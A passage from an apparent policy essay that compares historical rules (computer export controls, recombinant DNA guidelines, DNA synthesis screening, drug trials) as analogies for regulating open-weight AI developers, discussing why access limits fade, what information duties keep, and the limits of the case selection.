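| Powerful computers | Exporters from the United States | Within a few years at each level of speed | Licensing, for faster machines only | Physical machines from relatively few makers |
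| Recombinant DNA | Federally funded laboratories | From the start | Guidelines and local biosafety committees | Laboratories endangered their own staff first |
| DNA screening | Nobody by law; leading firms bound themselves | From the start | Shared database, software and standards | Suppliers see and can refuse each order |
| New drugs | Every maker, with the heaviest duty on the first | Usually after more than a decade | Trial results that later makers rely on | The regulator also binds followers |

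The access limits on encryption and computers lost their effect on each product as alternatives to it spread, while the guidelines, screening tools and trial results remained useful. This fits the theory that access limits delay the spread of a technology, while information can stay useful after a producer loses its lead. The cases also show that someone has to maintain what a rule produces. NIH revised its guidelines, the DNA consortium updated its database and the FDA kept the trial results on file. The information duty on computer exporters did not work because their records were incomplete.

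The kind of duty may explain little of the difference in outcomes. Export controls targeted foreign governments that badly wanted the technology and had the means to get it. The biologists and DNA companies mostly wanted to avoid the same disasters as the government. If an open-weight developer sees no benefit in following the leaders' practices, its case may be closer to the export cases, even if the duty concerns information.

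The time scales also differ greatly. DNA screening became a norm among leading firms within about ten years, but the government took almost 17 more years to replace its voluntary approach with the current policy. That delay mattered less than it would with open-weight models, because a supplier that starts screening late can still refuse future orders.

These five cases cannot show how often such rules succeed. They were chosen because they resemble the dispute over AI in some way and because historians or officials wrote about them, which probably favours rules that lasted. Other cases would give a different impression. The Stanford essay on SB 53, for example, used financial disclosure and nutrition labels and reached a much gloomier conclusion. Even three successes in three randomly drawn cases would prove little, because if such rules worked only 37% of the time, about one in every 20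 sets of three would still be all successes.
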